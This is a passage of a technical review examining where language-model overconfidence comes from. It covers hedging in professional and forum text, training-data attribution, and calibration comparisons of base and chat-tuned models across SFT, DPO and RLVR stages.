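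Other counts of hedging in biomedical text are lower. *Predicting speculation* reports 790 hedged sentences out of 5,003 (15.8%) in a later set of articles, and *Negation and uncertainty detection in clinical texts written in Spanish* cites 12% for abstracts in the Medline database. Some of the spread comes from annotators' judgment. Vincze and colleagues' two linguists had an agreement score of 84 out of 100 on hedge words in the radiology reports and 78 in the full papers, so a difference of a few points between two kinds of text means little.

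On any of these counts, at least four in five sentences contain no hedge. Some sentences don't need one, such as those giving a patient's age or a sample's temperature. These studies only counted words, so they don't show whether professional text is overconfident. To find out, researchers would have to check how often its unhedged claims are wrong.

### Textbooks

Textbooks best support the claim that professional text sounds sure. *Talking to Students* (Hyland, 1999) compared extracts from 21 textbooks in microbiology, marketing and applied linguistics with a similar set of research articles. The textbooks and articles differed markedly in how their writers signaled their attitude to their own statements.

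Drawing on Hyland and others, Morgan (2011) says in *A corpus based investigation into the relationship between propositional content and metadiscourse* that textbook authors address beginners and present knowledge as settled fact, while researchers write for peers who may disagree. In Morgan's example, a business communication textbook names "the most prevalent problem" in the field on the authority of one professor. It gives his title but no date, and mentions no rival view. A journal article on literacy cites two dated studies and claims only that schooling "can lead" to low attainment for some groups. Two extracts can't show how large the difference in certainty is.

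A textbook's firm tone is usually justified, because textbooks leave out most of what the field still disputes. A model is overconfident when it uses the same tone for a guess.

### Exam questions with answer keys

Exam keys are even more definite. They give a letter for each multiple-choice question, never "unsure" or "it depends", even when candidates may leave answers blank. In the Indian medical entrance exam, the penalty for wrong answers can make it sensible to skip a question, but the published key still has a letter for every question.

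If a model has no idea which of four exam options is right and puts 25% on each letter, its pretraining loss on the letter in the answer key is ln 4, or 1.386. If it instead puts 10% on "I'm not sure" and 22.5% on each letter, the loss is ln(1/0.225), or 1.492. Expressing doubt raises the loss by 0.105 on every question of this kind and never lowers it, because answer keys never contain those words. Training therefore pushes the probability of "I'm not sure" toward zero wherever the text looks like an exam.

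Exam text teaches a model to answer every question, but not to inflate the probabilities of the answer letters. A model that knows nothing about a question still does best by putting 25% on each of the four letters.

Exam writers also include the facts needed to answer the question. A bar-exam question on a breach of contract gives the dates, the terms and who did what, so that one option is clearly best. Real clients leave out many of these facts, and a good lawyer asks for them or says that the answer depends on them. A model trained on far more exam questions than client interviews may learn to treat a client's question as complete and fill the gaps with whatever facts would make one answer right.

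People who write the explanations in exam guides already know the correct answer, so the text after "the answer is C" argues for C and dismisses A, B and D. A model that guesses C and continues in this style will argue fluently for its guess. Exam guides are therefore a likely source of the habit described in the LessWrong post on distribution shift, in which a model defends what it has already written.

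### Guidelines, law and finance

Some professional writing uses words with agreed strengths. Many clinical guidelines use the GRADE system, in which "we recommend" marks a strong recommendation and "we suggest" a weak one. American tax lawyers also grade their written opinions. A "will" opinion is firmer than a "should" opinion, and "more likely than not" means a chance above 50%. A model that learned these terms and their meanings would have a good vocabulary for stating confidence. But law firms rarely publish opinion letters, so a model's training data probably contains far more court judgments.

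Judges write firmly because a court has to decide the case even when the judge finds the arguments evenly balanced, so their tone has little to do with probability. A judgment's wording also stays the same after the law changes, so a model can't tell from the wording of the old Indian rulings on specific performance that they are out of date.

Company filings have the opposite problem of hedging too much. The finance researchers Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald built word lists for annual reports because general-purpose dictionaries misclassify many financial terms. One list contains words that express uncertainty, such as "approximate" and "contingency", and others separate weak modal words ("might", "possibly") from strong ones ("must", "always"). These lists make hedges easy to count, but a "may" in a filing often reflects legal advice. Since 1995, American securities law has given companies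 some protection from lawsuits over their forecasts if they add meaningful cautionary statements. Companies therefore warn that sales may fall whether or not they expect it, and a model that copies this habit learns to attach the same warning to everything.

A bank analyst's report often has a one-word rating such as "buy" at the top and pages of disclaimers at the end. Some chatbot answers similarly give a definite figure and then advise the user to consult a professional. Such disclaimers protect the writer but don't identify which figures are uncertain.

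### How much professional text a model reads

The makers of most commercial models don't publish their training text, but some open corpora come with a breakdown. The Pile, which the research group EleutherAI released in 2020, is about 14% medical and biological articles from the archive PubMed Central, 3% abstracts from PubMed, 6% American court opinions and 5% posts from Stack Exchange, a network of mostly technical question-and-answer sites. Medical papers of the kind that hedge in every fifth or sixth sentence therefore make up a much larger share of it than court opinions do. Later open corpora consist mostly of filtered web pages that aren't labeled as professional or not, so any estimate of the share of professional text depends on how a classifier defines it.

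A base model imitates the kind of text its prompt resembles, so the amount of professional text in its training data matters less than it may seem. A patient's question about chest pain looks more like a post on a health forum than an article in a cardiology journal, and the closest match in the training text is whatever people wrote in reply to such posts. How people answer questions online is therefore at least as relevant as how specialists write for each other.

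Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, counted how often five hedges and seven boosters appear in questions and in answers in the Stack Exchange part of the Pile. Their totals suggest that people asking questions sound surer than people answering them.

| Phrases | Per million words in questions | Per million words in answers |
|---|---|---|
| All five hedges | 222 | 436 |
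| "I think" alone | 162 | 303 |
| The other four hedges | 60 | 134 |
| All seven boosters | 280 | 104 |
| "I know" alone | 245 | 69 |
| The other six boosters | 34 | 35 |

When the phrase "I know" is excluded, questions and answers contain boosters at the same rate. People asking for help tend to explain what they already understand, and they can use "I know" to do so without expressing certainty about an answer. Hedges, however, are still more than twice as common in answers as in questions when "I think" is excluded.

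Many of these hedges express politeness rather than doubt. Zhou and colleagues read a sample of answers by hand and found 25 uses of "I think" that softened an instruction or a correction, as in "I think you meant to write". A model could learn from such posts to write "I think" before a correction even when there is no reason to doubt it.

These counts seem to weigh against the pretraining explanation, since the answers contain four times as many of the listed hedges as listed boosters. But Zhou and colleagues also give rates per post, which support it. They found about 64 of the hedges per thousand answers, so more than nine in ten answers contain none of the five phrases. Some of these answers will hedge in other words, such as "probably", but the usual forum answer seems to be a plain statement with neither hedges nor boosters. A model that copied Stack Exchange would mostly write plain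 statements too.

"I don't know" is not on the list, so the counts don't show how often people reply with it. It is probably rare in answers, because someone who can't answer a forum question has no reason to post. People admit ignorance in the questions instead. In 34 of the uses of "I'm sure" that Zhou and colleagues read in questions, the asker admitted ignorance or appealed to fellow feeling, as in "I'm sure it's a simple error".

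### What certainty in a prompt does to a model

Zhou and colleagues also tested how models, mainly the original GPT-3 (a base model), react to such phrases. They added one of 50 expressions, such as "I'm certain it's", "maybe it's" or "Wikipedia says it's", after each trivia question and let the model complete the sentence. If the model had learned that people who sound sure are usually right, it should have answered more accurately after the firm phrases.

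GPT-3 answered less accurately after expressions of certainty than after expressions of doubt, averaging 40% and 47% correct over four sets of questions. On the TriviaQA questions, it got 42% right after "I'm certain it's", 56% after "I would need to double check but maybe it's", and 63% with nothing added. Zhou and colleagues repeated the TriviaQA test on five more models, up to GPT-4, which got 82% right after expressions of doubt and 79% after expressions of certainty. The difference was statistically significant in four of the six models. The smallest model did slightly better after expressions of certainty.

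They suggest that the models imitate forums, where people express certainty more often when asking questions and doubt more often when answering them. The detailed counts weaken this explanation. The phrases "I'm sure" and "I'm certain", with their uncontracted forms, are nearly as common in answers as in questions, at 20 against 27 per million words. Most of the lost accuracy came from phrases whose verbs take the truth of a claim for granted, such as "We realize it's", after which GPT-3 named the right capital city only 14% of the time. People usually follow "we realize it's" with a word like "difficult" or "late" rather than the name of a capital, and a model that does the same will get the question wrong.

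One result does fit the imitation account. People use the firm phrase "It must be" about twice as often in answers as in questions, and adding it gave GPT-3 its best score of any added phrase, 39%, on quiz questions from the television show *Jeopardy!* This is weak evidence because it comes from one phrase tested on 200 questions.

The experiment is more informative about how a prompt's wording affects the model's probabilities. When the prompt contained a hedge, GPT-3 spread its probability slightly more evenly over the answers below its first choice, on all four sets of questions. Demanding certainty in the prompt may have the opposite effect. That is another reason to be careful with John and colleagues' test, whose prompt demanded a definitive verdict.

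Numbers did no better than words. With the phrase "I'm 90% sure it's" added, GPT-3 answered 57% of TriviaQA questions correctly. Accuracy usually peaked when the phrase gave a figure between 70% and 90%, and fell at 100%. To see why, Zhou and colleagues read 100 uses of "100%" in Stack Exchange posts. In 44 of them the writer negated it, and half of those were admissions of doubt such as "I'm not 100% sure". Only three claimed complete certainty. They also found that percentages in the Pile cluster at 50, 95 and 100, partly because scientists often write "95% confidence interval".

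The number 95 appears constantly in this text, which almost never shows a person stating a confidence and then turning out to be right or wrong. A model trained on it can learn which numbers people write, but has little chance to learn how often claims made with those numbers should be true. This is a plausible reason for verbalized confidence to be high and uninformative even before any post-training. It remains a hypothesis because Zhou and colleagues put the numbers into the prompt and did not ask the model for its own.

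Researchers ran one small test of whether GPT-3 could place hedges itself. They showed it 50 solved questions in which a hedge followed the answer whenever the model's own probability for the right answer was low. On 100 new questions, GPT-3 was right 74% of the time when it added a hedge and 83% when it didn't, so the hedges carried a little information about its accuracy. Boosters used in place of hedges carried none, as GPT-3 was right 80% of the time with a booster and 79% without.

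### Tracing stated confidence back to training text

In their document comparison, Xia and colleagues use a method called TracVC to try to connect particular statements of confidence to particular training documents, which neither the forum counts nor the prompt tests do. This is useful because the uncertainty a model expresses has several possible sources. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) lists the conversation, biases in the data and the alignment procedure.

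The model gives a short answer a to a question q. In response to a second prompt p, it then writes a number c between 0.0 and 1.0 for the probability that the answer is correct. Xia and colleagues used a search engine that ranks documents by shared words to find ten documents that resemble q and a, and ten that resemble p and c. They searched the pretraining text and the post-training data separately.

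To score a document d, the method computes the gradient of the model's loss on it, which is the direction in which training on that document would push the model. It computes the same for the whole exchange (q, a, p, c) and takes the cosine of the angle between the two:

$$\psi(d) = \frac{\nabla \ell(d)\cdot\nabla \ell(q,a,p,c)}{\|\nabla \ell(d)\|\,\|\nabla \ell(q,a,p,c)\|}$$

A high ψ means that a training step on the document would also have made this exchange more likely. Ten documents in each set give 100 pairs per question. The content-groundness ratio is the number of pairs in which the document about the subject has the higher score, divided by the number in which the document about confidence does. A ratio above 1 means that the document about the subject usually scores higher.

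Xia and colleagues applied this to 11 open models and five sets of general questions. The 11 are versions of four models at different points of post-training: OLMo2-13B, OLMo2-7B, the older OLMo-7B, and Tulu 3, a version of Llama-3.1-8B with public post-training data. Only the three OLMo models had searchable pretraining text.

| Finished model | Ratio, pretraining documents | Ratio, post-training documents | Ratio, both | Share of pairs won by documents on the subject |
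|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 44% |
| OLMo2-7B | 1.12 | 1.72 | 1.42 | 59% |
| OLMo-7B | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.16 | 54% |

The last column, which is calculated from the ratio for both sources, shows that the differences are modest. Even in OLMo2-13B, the model that Xia and colleagues single out as imitating the language of certainty, documents on the subject win 44% of the comparisons. The researchers suggest that larger models may be more sensitive to surface style, but they had only one model of that size.

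In all three models, the ratio is lower for pretraining documents than for post-training ones, so the pretraining text pulls more toward general talk of confidence. This mildly favors pretraining as the source of the stated numbers. The format of the data may also explain the difference. Post-training data consist largely of questions with answers, as the test does, so a post-training document on the right subject would also match the test's form, which would raise its score.

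The split between the two stages is less clear when Xia and colleagues look only at the most influential document for each question. For OLMo2-13B and OLMo-7B, more than half of these were pretraining documents about confidence, while for OLMo2-7B the largest group was documents on the subject. They also write that post-training data were the more influential source for OLMo-7B, which can't be right if more than half of its top documents came from pretraining. The average scores differ again, since in OLMo2-13B the documents on the subject had the higher average influence but lost most of the paired comparisons. Xia and colleagues warn against relying on the top document alone.

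Later post-training steps changed the ratio in different directions. DPO or RLVR raised it for OLMo-7B and the Llama model but not for the two OLMo2 models. The ratio generally stayed on the same side of 1, which Xia and colleagues take as a sign that pretraining may decide which side a model falls on. The evidence for this is weak because the comparison across steps used only post-training documents and began with models that had already been through SFT, so it can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of SFT.

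Xia and colleagues also acknowledge limits in how they chose the documents. Word matching misses documents that make the same point in other words and can retrieve irrelevant ones that share a term. Ten documents are a tiny part of a corpus. A document can also be about both the subject and confidence.

Another problem, more important for explaining overconfidence, is that TracVC's ratio hardly depends on what confidence the model stated. When Xia and colleagues recomputed the ratios with the stated number left out of the exchange, the ratios barely changed, going from 0.78 to 0.75 for OLMo2-13B, from 1.42 to 1.41 for OLMo2-7B and from 1.16 to 1.17 for OLMo-7B. They present this as evidence that the method is robust. But a model that answered "0.5" every time could get much the same ratio as one that answered "1.0", so TracVC can suggest where a model learned to talk about confidence but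 not why its numbers are too high.

None of the five question sets covers medicine, law or finance. The closest to a professional exam is SciQ, a set of school-level science questions, where both 7B models had their lowest ratios (1.32 for OLMo2-7B and 1.05 for OLMo-7B). If that pattern carried over to medical or bar exams, generic phrases would influence stated confidence more on those exams than they do on trivia questions. But the differences are small, and OLMo2-13B did not show the pattern.

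## Base and chat-tuned versions of the same model on general questions

To find out when a model's probabilities become inflated, researchers compare checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights from different points in its training. Counts of hedges in professional text can't show this. Researchers ask the base model and its chat-tuned version the same questions and measure each one's confidence from its probabilities. Both versions learned from the same pretraining text, so that text alone can't explain why one is more overconfident than the other. Researchers also need the checkpoints in between to see which step of post-training made the difference.

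For open questions, researchers usually average the token probabilities with a geometric mean. For an answer whose T tokens have probabilities $p_1$ to $p_T$,

$$\bar{p} = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t\right)^{1/T}$$

The geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities is at least as high as the probability of the whole answer, and usually higher. If a model gives the first token of a three-token name a probability of 0.86 and is certain of the other two, its probability for the name is 0.86, but the geometric mean is 0.95. The measure therefore makes every model look somewhat more confident than it is, and it can mislead when one version writes much longer answers than the other.

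### The comparisons of 2023

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made this kind of comparison well known. It compares GPT-4 before and after post-training on a subset of MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects. For each version, OpenAI sorted the probabilities that the model gave to the letters A to D into bins and plotted the share of right answers in each bin. The base model's confidence generally matched its accuracy, but the match was significantly worse after post-training.

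GPT-4's base and post-trained versions scored equally well on average on the exams' multiple-choice questions. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, the base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5. RLHF improved that score substantially, but it also made the model's probabilities less reliable.

OpenAI published no ECE, no checkpoints between the two versions and few details of the training. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites OpenAI for the claim that instruction tuning and RLHF both hurt calibration, but two plots of the first and last versions can't separate the effect of instruction tuning from that of RLHF.

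*Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (2023) compared open base Llama models of 7 billion to 70 billion parameters with two chat-tuned relatives, Vicuna and Llama-2-Chat, on seven tasks. It examined how the tuned models' calibration differs from that of their well-calibrated base models.

Zhu and colleagues measured calibration during both pretraining and post-training. For pretraining, they used Pythia, a family of eight base models with public checkpoints, all trained on the Pile. They tested the models on predicting the next token of ordinary text, predicting the first token of a name in Wikipedia text, and answering MMLU questions. Calibration generally improved with model size and longer training. On MMLU, the Pythia models scored barely above chance at every size, but their expected calibration error fell steadily as size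 increased because larger models gave lower probabilities to answers they didn't know. If pretraining text taught models to be overconfident on exam questions, more training on it should have made calibration worse.

The post-training experiments ran SFT on the base model LLaMA-7B with each of two datasets, both cut to about 11,000 examples. A GPT model generated Alpaca's examples by expanding 175 human-written tasks, while volunteers wrote OpenAssistant's. SFT generally harmed calibration on all three tasks, and Alpaca did more harm than OpenAssistant. Accuracy stayed roughly stable, so SFT had changed the model's probabilities more than its knowledge. Three epochs (passes through the data) of RLHF on top of the Alpaca model did no significant further harm.

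A later paper, *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025), tested models on questions about cause and effect and found the same pattern. Pythia-7B had an ECE of 0.13, and Dolly, a version of it fine-tuned on instructions, had 0.36. But base models are not always well calibrated. The base version of Qwen-7B had an ECE of 0.493 and answered only 32.8% of the questions correctly. The best-calibrated models in the study were also the least accurate, and a model with little knowledge can be well calibrated by spreading its probability evenly.

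### Five pairs of models

Huang and colleagues made the largest comparison, which found 10 to 35 times as many confident errors after tuning. They used 12,509 questions from PopQA and 9,758 from TriviaQA, both trivia benchmarks. The models always wrote their most probable next token, and a program counted an answer as right if it contained one of the correct names in the Wikidata database.

The paper sorts every answer by whether it was right and whether its confidence reached 0.95, so readers can calculate how often each model's most confident answers were right.

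| Model | Base: answers at 0.95 or above | Base: share right | Chat-tuned: answers at 0.95 or above | Chat-tuned: share right | Rise in confident errors | ECE, base to chat-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2,475 | 96% | 5,499 | 75% | 14.1 times | 0.097 to 0.378 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,935 | 97% | 6,908 | 74% | 35.4 times | 0.042 to 0.400 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1,444 | 97% | 5,592 | 89% | 15.7 times | 0.018 to 0.262 |
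| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 1,746 | 97% | 5,326 | 89% | 10.0 times | 0.017 to 0.264 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2,831 | 96% | 8,788 | 77% | 19.8 times | 0.066 to 0.371 |

The base version of Mistral-7B gave 2,475 answers with a confidence of 0.95 or more, and 2,378 of them were right. The chat-tuned version gave 5,499 such answers, and 4,133 were right. Confident errors rose 14-fold, from 97 to 1,366. Part of the increase comes from the tuned model giving 2.2 times as many confident answers, which isn't a fault if they are right. The rest comes from a higher error rate among those answers, which rose from 3.9% to 24.8%, or 6.3 times.

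The share of confident answers that are wrong is more informative than the ratio of tuned-model to base-model confident errors because it describes what a user faces. Someone who trusted answers given with at least 0.95 confidence would be wrong about once in 25 answers with the base model and about once in four with the tuned model. The ratio is also a poor guide to which model is worse because it depends heavily on a very small number of base-model errors. The tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B made 15.7 times as many confident errors as its base model, and the tuned Mistral-7B made 14.1 times as many, but 89% of the tuned LLaMA's confident answers were right, against 75% of the tuned Mistral's.

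If the tuned Mistral's confidence were accurate at face value, it would have made at most 275 errors in its 5,499 confident answers. The geometric mean is a lenient measure, but even if every answer had three tokens and only just reached the threshold, a calibrated model would be right 86% of the time and make about 784 errors. The tuned model made 1,366. The same leniency would account for the errors of the tuned LLaMA and Mistral-Nemo at this threshold, but not for the sharp rise in their ECEs, because Huang and colleagues measured the base models in the same way and found them well calibrated.

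### Where the wrong answers come from

Most of these errors are plausible. The tuned Qwen3-8B named Saskatoon as the capital of Saskatchewan with a confidence of 0.987. The capital is Regina, but Saskatoon is the larger city. Two annotators read 500 confident errors. In 44% of them, the answer was closely related to the right one, such as another author of spy novels. In 32% it was a better-known example of the same kind, in 15% it was a contemporary, and in 9% it was an invented number or name that sounded right.

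Models learn associations like these from pretraining text, so many of the wrong answers probably come from pretraining. Post-training then raises the probability of an answer that was already a leading candidate. The base models usually gave wrong answers of this kind a confidence below 0.95. This fits the combined account, in which confident errors require both stages.

Confident errors were most common for subjects whose Wikipedia pages get between ten and ten thousand views a month. Tuning also made it harder to catch errors by sampling several answers to the same question. Disagreement among the samples ranked a wrong answer as more doubtful than a right one 78% of the time with the base models, but only 51% of the time, about chance, with the tuned models. The network still contains some information about correctness. Simple classifiers that read the middle layers of a DPO-trained Mistral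 ranked confident right answers above confident errors about 77% of the time, no worse than for the base model.

### Two sets of counts

The paper gives conflicting figures for Mistral-7B. Its main table lists 97 confident errors for the base model and 1,366 for the tuned one, but an appendix breakdown by benchmark and the paper's test of the chat template both give 63 and 1,630. In the main table, accuracy falls with tuning from 52.3% to 41.6%. In the breakdown, it rises from 28.5% to 38.2% on PopQA and from 45.1% to 59.6% on TriviaQA, or from about 36% to 48% overall.

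Huang and colleagues don't explain the difference. Different prompts or different rules for extracting the answer may be responsible. The breakdown allows the same calculation as before. The base model gave 5,935 answers at a confidence of 0.95 or more, 99% of them right, and the tuned model gave 10,603, 85% of them right. This fall is smaller than the one from 96% to 75%. For this model, the tuned version is less reliable than the base version when they are most confident, but the size of the gap is uncertain, and so is the claim that tuning lowered accuracy.

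The scoring method could also make tuned models look worse. A base model that has just seen two solved examples answers with a bare name. A chat-tuned model may add words or give a longer form of the name, and a program that compares text may then mark a correct answer wrong. The annotators judged 493 of the 500 confident errors to be real errors, so this problem has little effect on the counts of confident errors. But they read only confident errors, and wrongly marked answers would mostly fall below the 0.95 threshold. This is because a chatty answer's filler words could easily have been different, which usually lowers its geometric mean. These wrongly marked answers would lower the tuned models' accuracy and inflate their ECEs.

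### The same questions without the chat template

Unlike base models, chat-tuned models are trained with a chat template, the markers that separate the user's text from the model's own. The template might cause some of the tuned models' confidence. To test this, Huang and colleagues also gave the tuned models questions after the letter "Q", with no template.

| Model | Base model | Chat-tuned, no template | Chat-tuned, with template | Share of the added errors that remain without the template |
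|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 | 51% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 378 | 924 | 34% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 18 | 108 | 637 | 15% |

All three tuned models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as their base models. Tuning had changed their weights in a way that raises confidence whatever the format. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues reached the same conclusion by asking models directly for their confidence. The tuned models were worse calibrated than the base models with or without the template.

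Huang and colleagues go further and claim that the changed weights account for most of the overconfidence. Their counts support this only for Mistral, and only barely. For LLaMA-3-8B, removing the template eliminated 85% of the added errors. A better reading is that post-training teaches a model to express certainty mainly in its role as an assistant, and that some of this certainty carries over to other text. Post-training is still the source, because the template has no learned effect on a model that was never trained on it.

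The test was also less controlled than they describe. They call the tuned models' bare prompt identical to the base models' prompt, but the prompts they print differ. The base models' prompt included two solved examples and an instruction to give only a name, and the tuned models' bare prompt had neither.

### One step at a time

Huang and colleagues tested two series of open models with public checkpoints to find which post-training step does the harm. One series starts from LLaMA-3.1-8B and follows the Tülu 3 recipe of SFT on about 940,000 examples, then DPO, then RLVR. Answers stayed about three tokens long throughout this series, so the geometric mean is a fair measure.

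| LLaMA-3.1-8B after | Confident errors | Share of all answers at 0.95 or above | Share of those that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 63 | 6.8% | 96% |
| SFT | 258 | 14.4% | 92% |
| DPO | 621 | 24.1% | 88% |
| RLVR | 852 | 28.5% | 87% |

Confident errors rose at every training step. DPO added the most, 363, compared with 231 for RLVR and 195 for SFT. But SFT lowered the share of confident answers that were right by about four points, slightly more than DPO did and about twice as much as RLVR. In this series, the problem began with SFT and worsened with each later step, so neither SFT nor preference fine-tuning is the only cause.

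The other series starts from Mistral-7B and runs through SFT and DPO to Zephyr, an early open chatbot. Confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after SFT, mostly because of answer length, then rose to 655 after DPO. The SFT model answered in sentences of about ten tokens. For an eleven-token sentence to reach a geometric mean of 0.95, the entire sentence needs a probability of 0.57, including words like "the" and "official" that the model could easily have replaced. With the threshold lowered to 0.80, the SFT model made more confident errors than the base model, 1,473 against 1,341.

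Length can't explain the jump after DPO, because Zephyr's answers were about three times as long again. DPO must have made the model nearly certain of its phrasing as well as its facts, so the 655 errors partly measure its certainty about phrasing.

Huang and colleagues try to get around the problem by looking only at the first token of each answer. At each step in both series, the model's probability was spread less widely over possible first tokens. For the LLaMA series, where answers begin with the name, this is good evidence that the model had become more confident in its answer. It is weaker evidence for Zephyr, which answers in full sentences, because the first token is often "The".

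They also suggest that SFT starts the problem because its loss rewards putting all the probability on the next token in the example. But pretraining uses the same loss and the base models were well calibrated, so there must be another difference between the two stages that helps explain the problem, such as the size or variety of the data.

### A ceiling on DPO's margin

Huang and colleagues tested whether DPO's unlimited margin causes confident errors by adding a ceiling. Their version of the loss replaces the scaled margin βΔ with the smaller of βΔ and

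$$M_{\max} = M_0 \exp\left(-\gamma\,\frac{H_{\text{ref}}}{\ln |\mathcal{V}|}\right)$$

where $H_{\text{ref}}$ is the entropy of the reference model's first token, $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the number of tokens in its vocabulary, and $M_0$ = 3.8 and γ = 1 are constants. Once βΔ reaches the ceiling, the gradient on that pair is zero and the push stops. The ceiling is lower when the reference model is unsure, so that training can't make a model certain about something it never knew.

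In practice the ceiling hardly changes. Mistral-7B-Instruct has an average first-token entropy of about 0.9 and a log vocabulary size of 10.4, which puts the ceiling at 3.5 instead of 3.8. In a pilot on 2,000 questions, ordinary DPO left 153 confident errors, a fixed ceiling left 142, and an adjustable one left 138, so the benefit seems to come from having a ceiling at all.

The main experiment trained Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had already been post-trained, on 3,000 preference pairs for up to ten epochs. Before this extra training, the model made 1,615 confident errors on the trivia questions.

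| Epochs | Confident errors, ordinary DPO | Confident errors, with ceiling | Accuracy, ordinary DPO | Accuracy, with ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| 3 | 1,890 | 1,612 | 46.8% | 47.5% |
| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | 42.9% | 47.6% |

After eight epochs, the run with the ceiling had 850 fewer confident errors (35%) than the run without it. Since the runs differed only in the ceiling, this is good evidence that an unlimited margin can cause confident errors. After one epoch, the difference was only 39 errors (2.4%). Few developers would train on the same 3,000 pairs for eight epochs, so the experiment is better evidence of what DPO can do than of what it usually does. The ceiling mostly prevented new errors. Nearly all of the 1,615 initial errors remained, and the ECE still rose from 0.279 after one epoch to 0.363 after ten.

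Variations on this experiment only partly support the mechanism. A smaller β should allow a larger gap, and after one epoch of ordinary DPO, confident errors rose from 1,595 at β = 0.2 to 1,630 at 0.1 and 1,701 at 0.05. But ordinary DPO on another preference dataset, Anthropic's HH-RLHF, produced 1,718 confident errors even though the margin between the model's top two first tokens barely grew. On Qwen3-8B, DPO caused no runaway growth and the ceiling made no difference. The size of the margin is therefore one of several causes of confident errors.

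### Does SFT or preference fine-tuning do the damage?

Studies that separate the steps disagree most about SFT.

| Study | SFT data | Calibration after SFT | Calibration after preference or reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | About 11,000 general instructions | Worse | No further harm from RLHF |
| *Causal Understanding by LLMs* | General instructions | Worse | – |
| *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) | Large mixtures of general instructions | Worse | – |
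| Huang and colleagues, LLaMA series | About 940,000 general instructions | Somewhat worse | Worse again after DPO and after RLVR |
| *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* | General conversations | Little harm | Much worse after DPO |
| *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) | Answers to the kinds of question in the test | Good | Worse after DPO and reinforcement learning |
| *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) | Correct decisions on the kinds of question in the test | Better | Still overconfident after reinforcement learning |

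The type of data explains part of the disagreement. In both studies where SFT gave good calibration outright, the training examples were correct answers to the same kinds of question as the test, and on those questions SFT's loss favors accurate probabilities. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, the starting model was already highly overconfident, with most confidence scores near 1. SFT lowered its ECE to about 7% on a commonsense quiz and 4% on a content-moderation task. GRPO, the RLVR algorithm, raised accuracy more than SFT did but left most scores near 1.

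Ordinary chatbot SFT, by contrast, uses instructions to write emails, summarize articles or explain ideas, which give the model little information about how often its medical or trivia answers are right. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* treats this as a mismatch between tuning data and test data, and cites evidence that fine-tuning makes a model's internal features less diverse. One of its two SFT datasets was the Tülu 3 mixture, which was also used to tune Huang and colleagues' LLaMA series, and both studies found that it harmed calibration.

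The same paper tested label smoothing as a remedy. Normally, the target for each token puts all the probability on the token in the example. Label smoothing leaves most of it there and spreads the rest over the other tokens, so training no longer rewards complete certainty. This reduced calibration error for every combination of model and dataset, with little loss of accuracy. So some of the harm from SFT comes from training toward complete certainty on a limited set of examples.

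Variety in the examples may matter for a related reason. Huang and colleagues point out that SFT pushes less strongly toward a token as the token's probability rises. In varied human writing, several words could come next, so each one's probability stays well below 1. Alpaca's examples are much more alike than OpenAssistant's, which would make it easier for a model to become certain of them, and Alpaca did more harm. However, Zhu and colleagues compared only these two datasets, which differ in more than variety.

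Calibration also depends on how the preference data are built. *Know When You're Wrong* trained copies of one chat-tuned model, Qwen3-4B, by SFT and by DPO on the same data. For multiple-choice tasks, the preferred answer was the right option and the rejected answer was a random wrong one, so nothing in the pairs discouraged DPO from widening the gap between their probabilities, and β was only 0.05. For math and trivia, the rejected answer was an empty string, which can teach a model to answer rather than stay silent but not which answers to doubt. DPO produced poor calibration here, as expected from its loss on such pairs. Pairs in which raters sometimes preferred the cautious answer might have harmed calibration less.

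Training length affects calibration in SFT as well as DPO. After one epoch, Zhu and colleagues' OpenAssistant model was better calibrated on MMLU than the original LLaMA, possibly because it had learned to follow the format of the questions. That epoch was only about 86 updates at their batch size. Over the next two epochs, its calibration quickly became worse than LLaMA's. With LoRA, the ECE often rose by only about 0.001 per epoch. A study that stops early or trains few parameters can therefore conclude that SFT is harmless when a longer run would have worsened calibration.

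The studies also measure calibration differently. Two of Zhu and colleagues' three tasks ask a model to continue ordinary text, which a chat-tuned model no longer does by default, so worse calibration on those tasks doesn't necessarily mean overconfident answers. But their MMLU results showed the same pattern. The Mistral comparison in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* measured a model's confidence in the meaning of its answer, not in the phrasing. That may be why its SFT model looked well calibrated, while the first-token measure suggested that a closely related Mistral series had already become more certain at the SFT stage.

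None of this explains why RLHF didn't worsen calibration in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. Their use of LoRA may be part of the reason, but they also started from a model that three epochs of training on Alpaca had already made overconfident, so RLHF had less calibration to damage. An RLHF run that updated all the weights of a well-calibrated SFT model would be a better test.

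## What can make a base-versus-chat comparison mislead

Researchers usually prompt a base model and its chat-tuned version differently, and the two versions tend to write in different formats and often choose different answers. Any of these differences can raise or lower a calibration score, so part of the gap reported above may come from how researchers set up the comparisons.

### The chat template

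A study that gives the chat template only to the tuned model measures the combined effect of tuning and template. Huang and colleagues tested without the template and found that some overconfidence remained, but the share varied widely between models. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured the two effects separately on MMLU with six open models. They scored each base model, its tuned version on the same plain prompt, and the tuned version inside its template.

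| Model | ECE, base | ECE, tuned, plain prompt | ECE, tuned, with template | Template's share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 57% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 1% |
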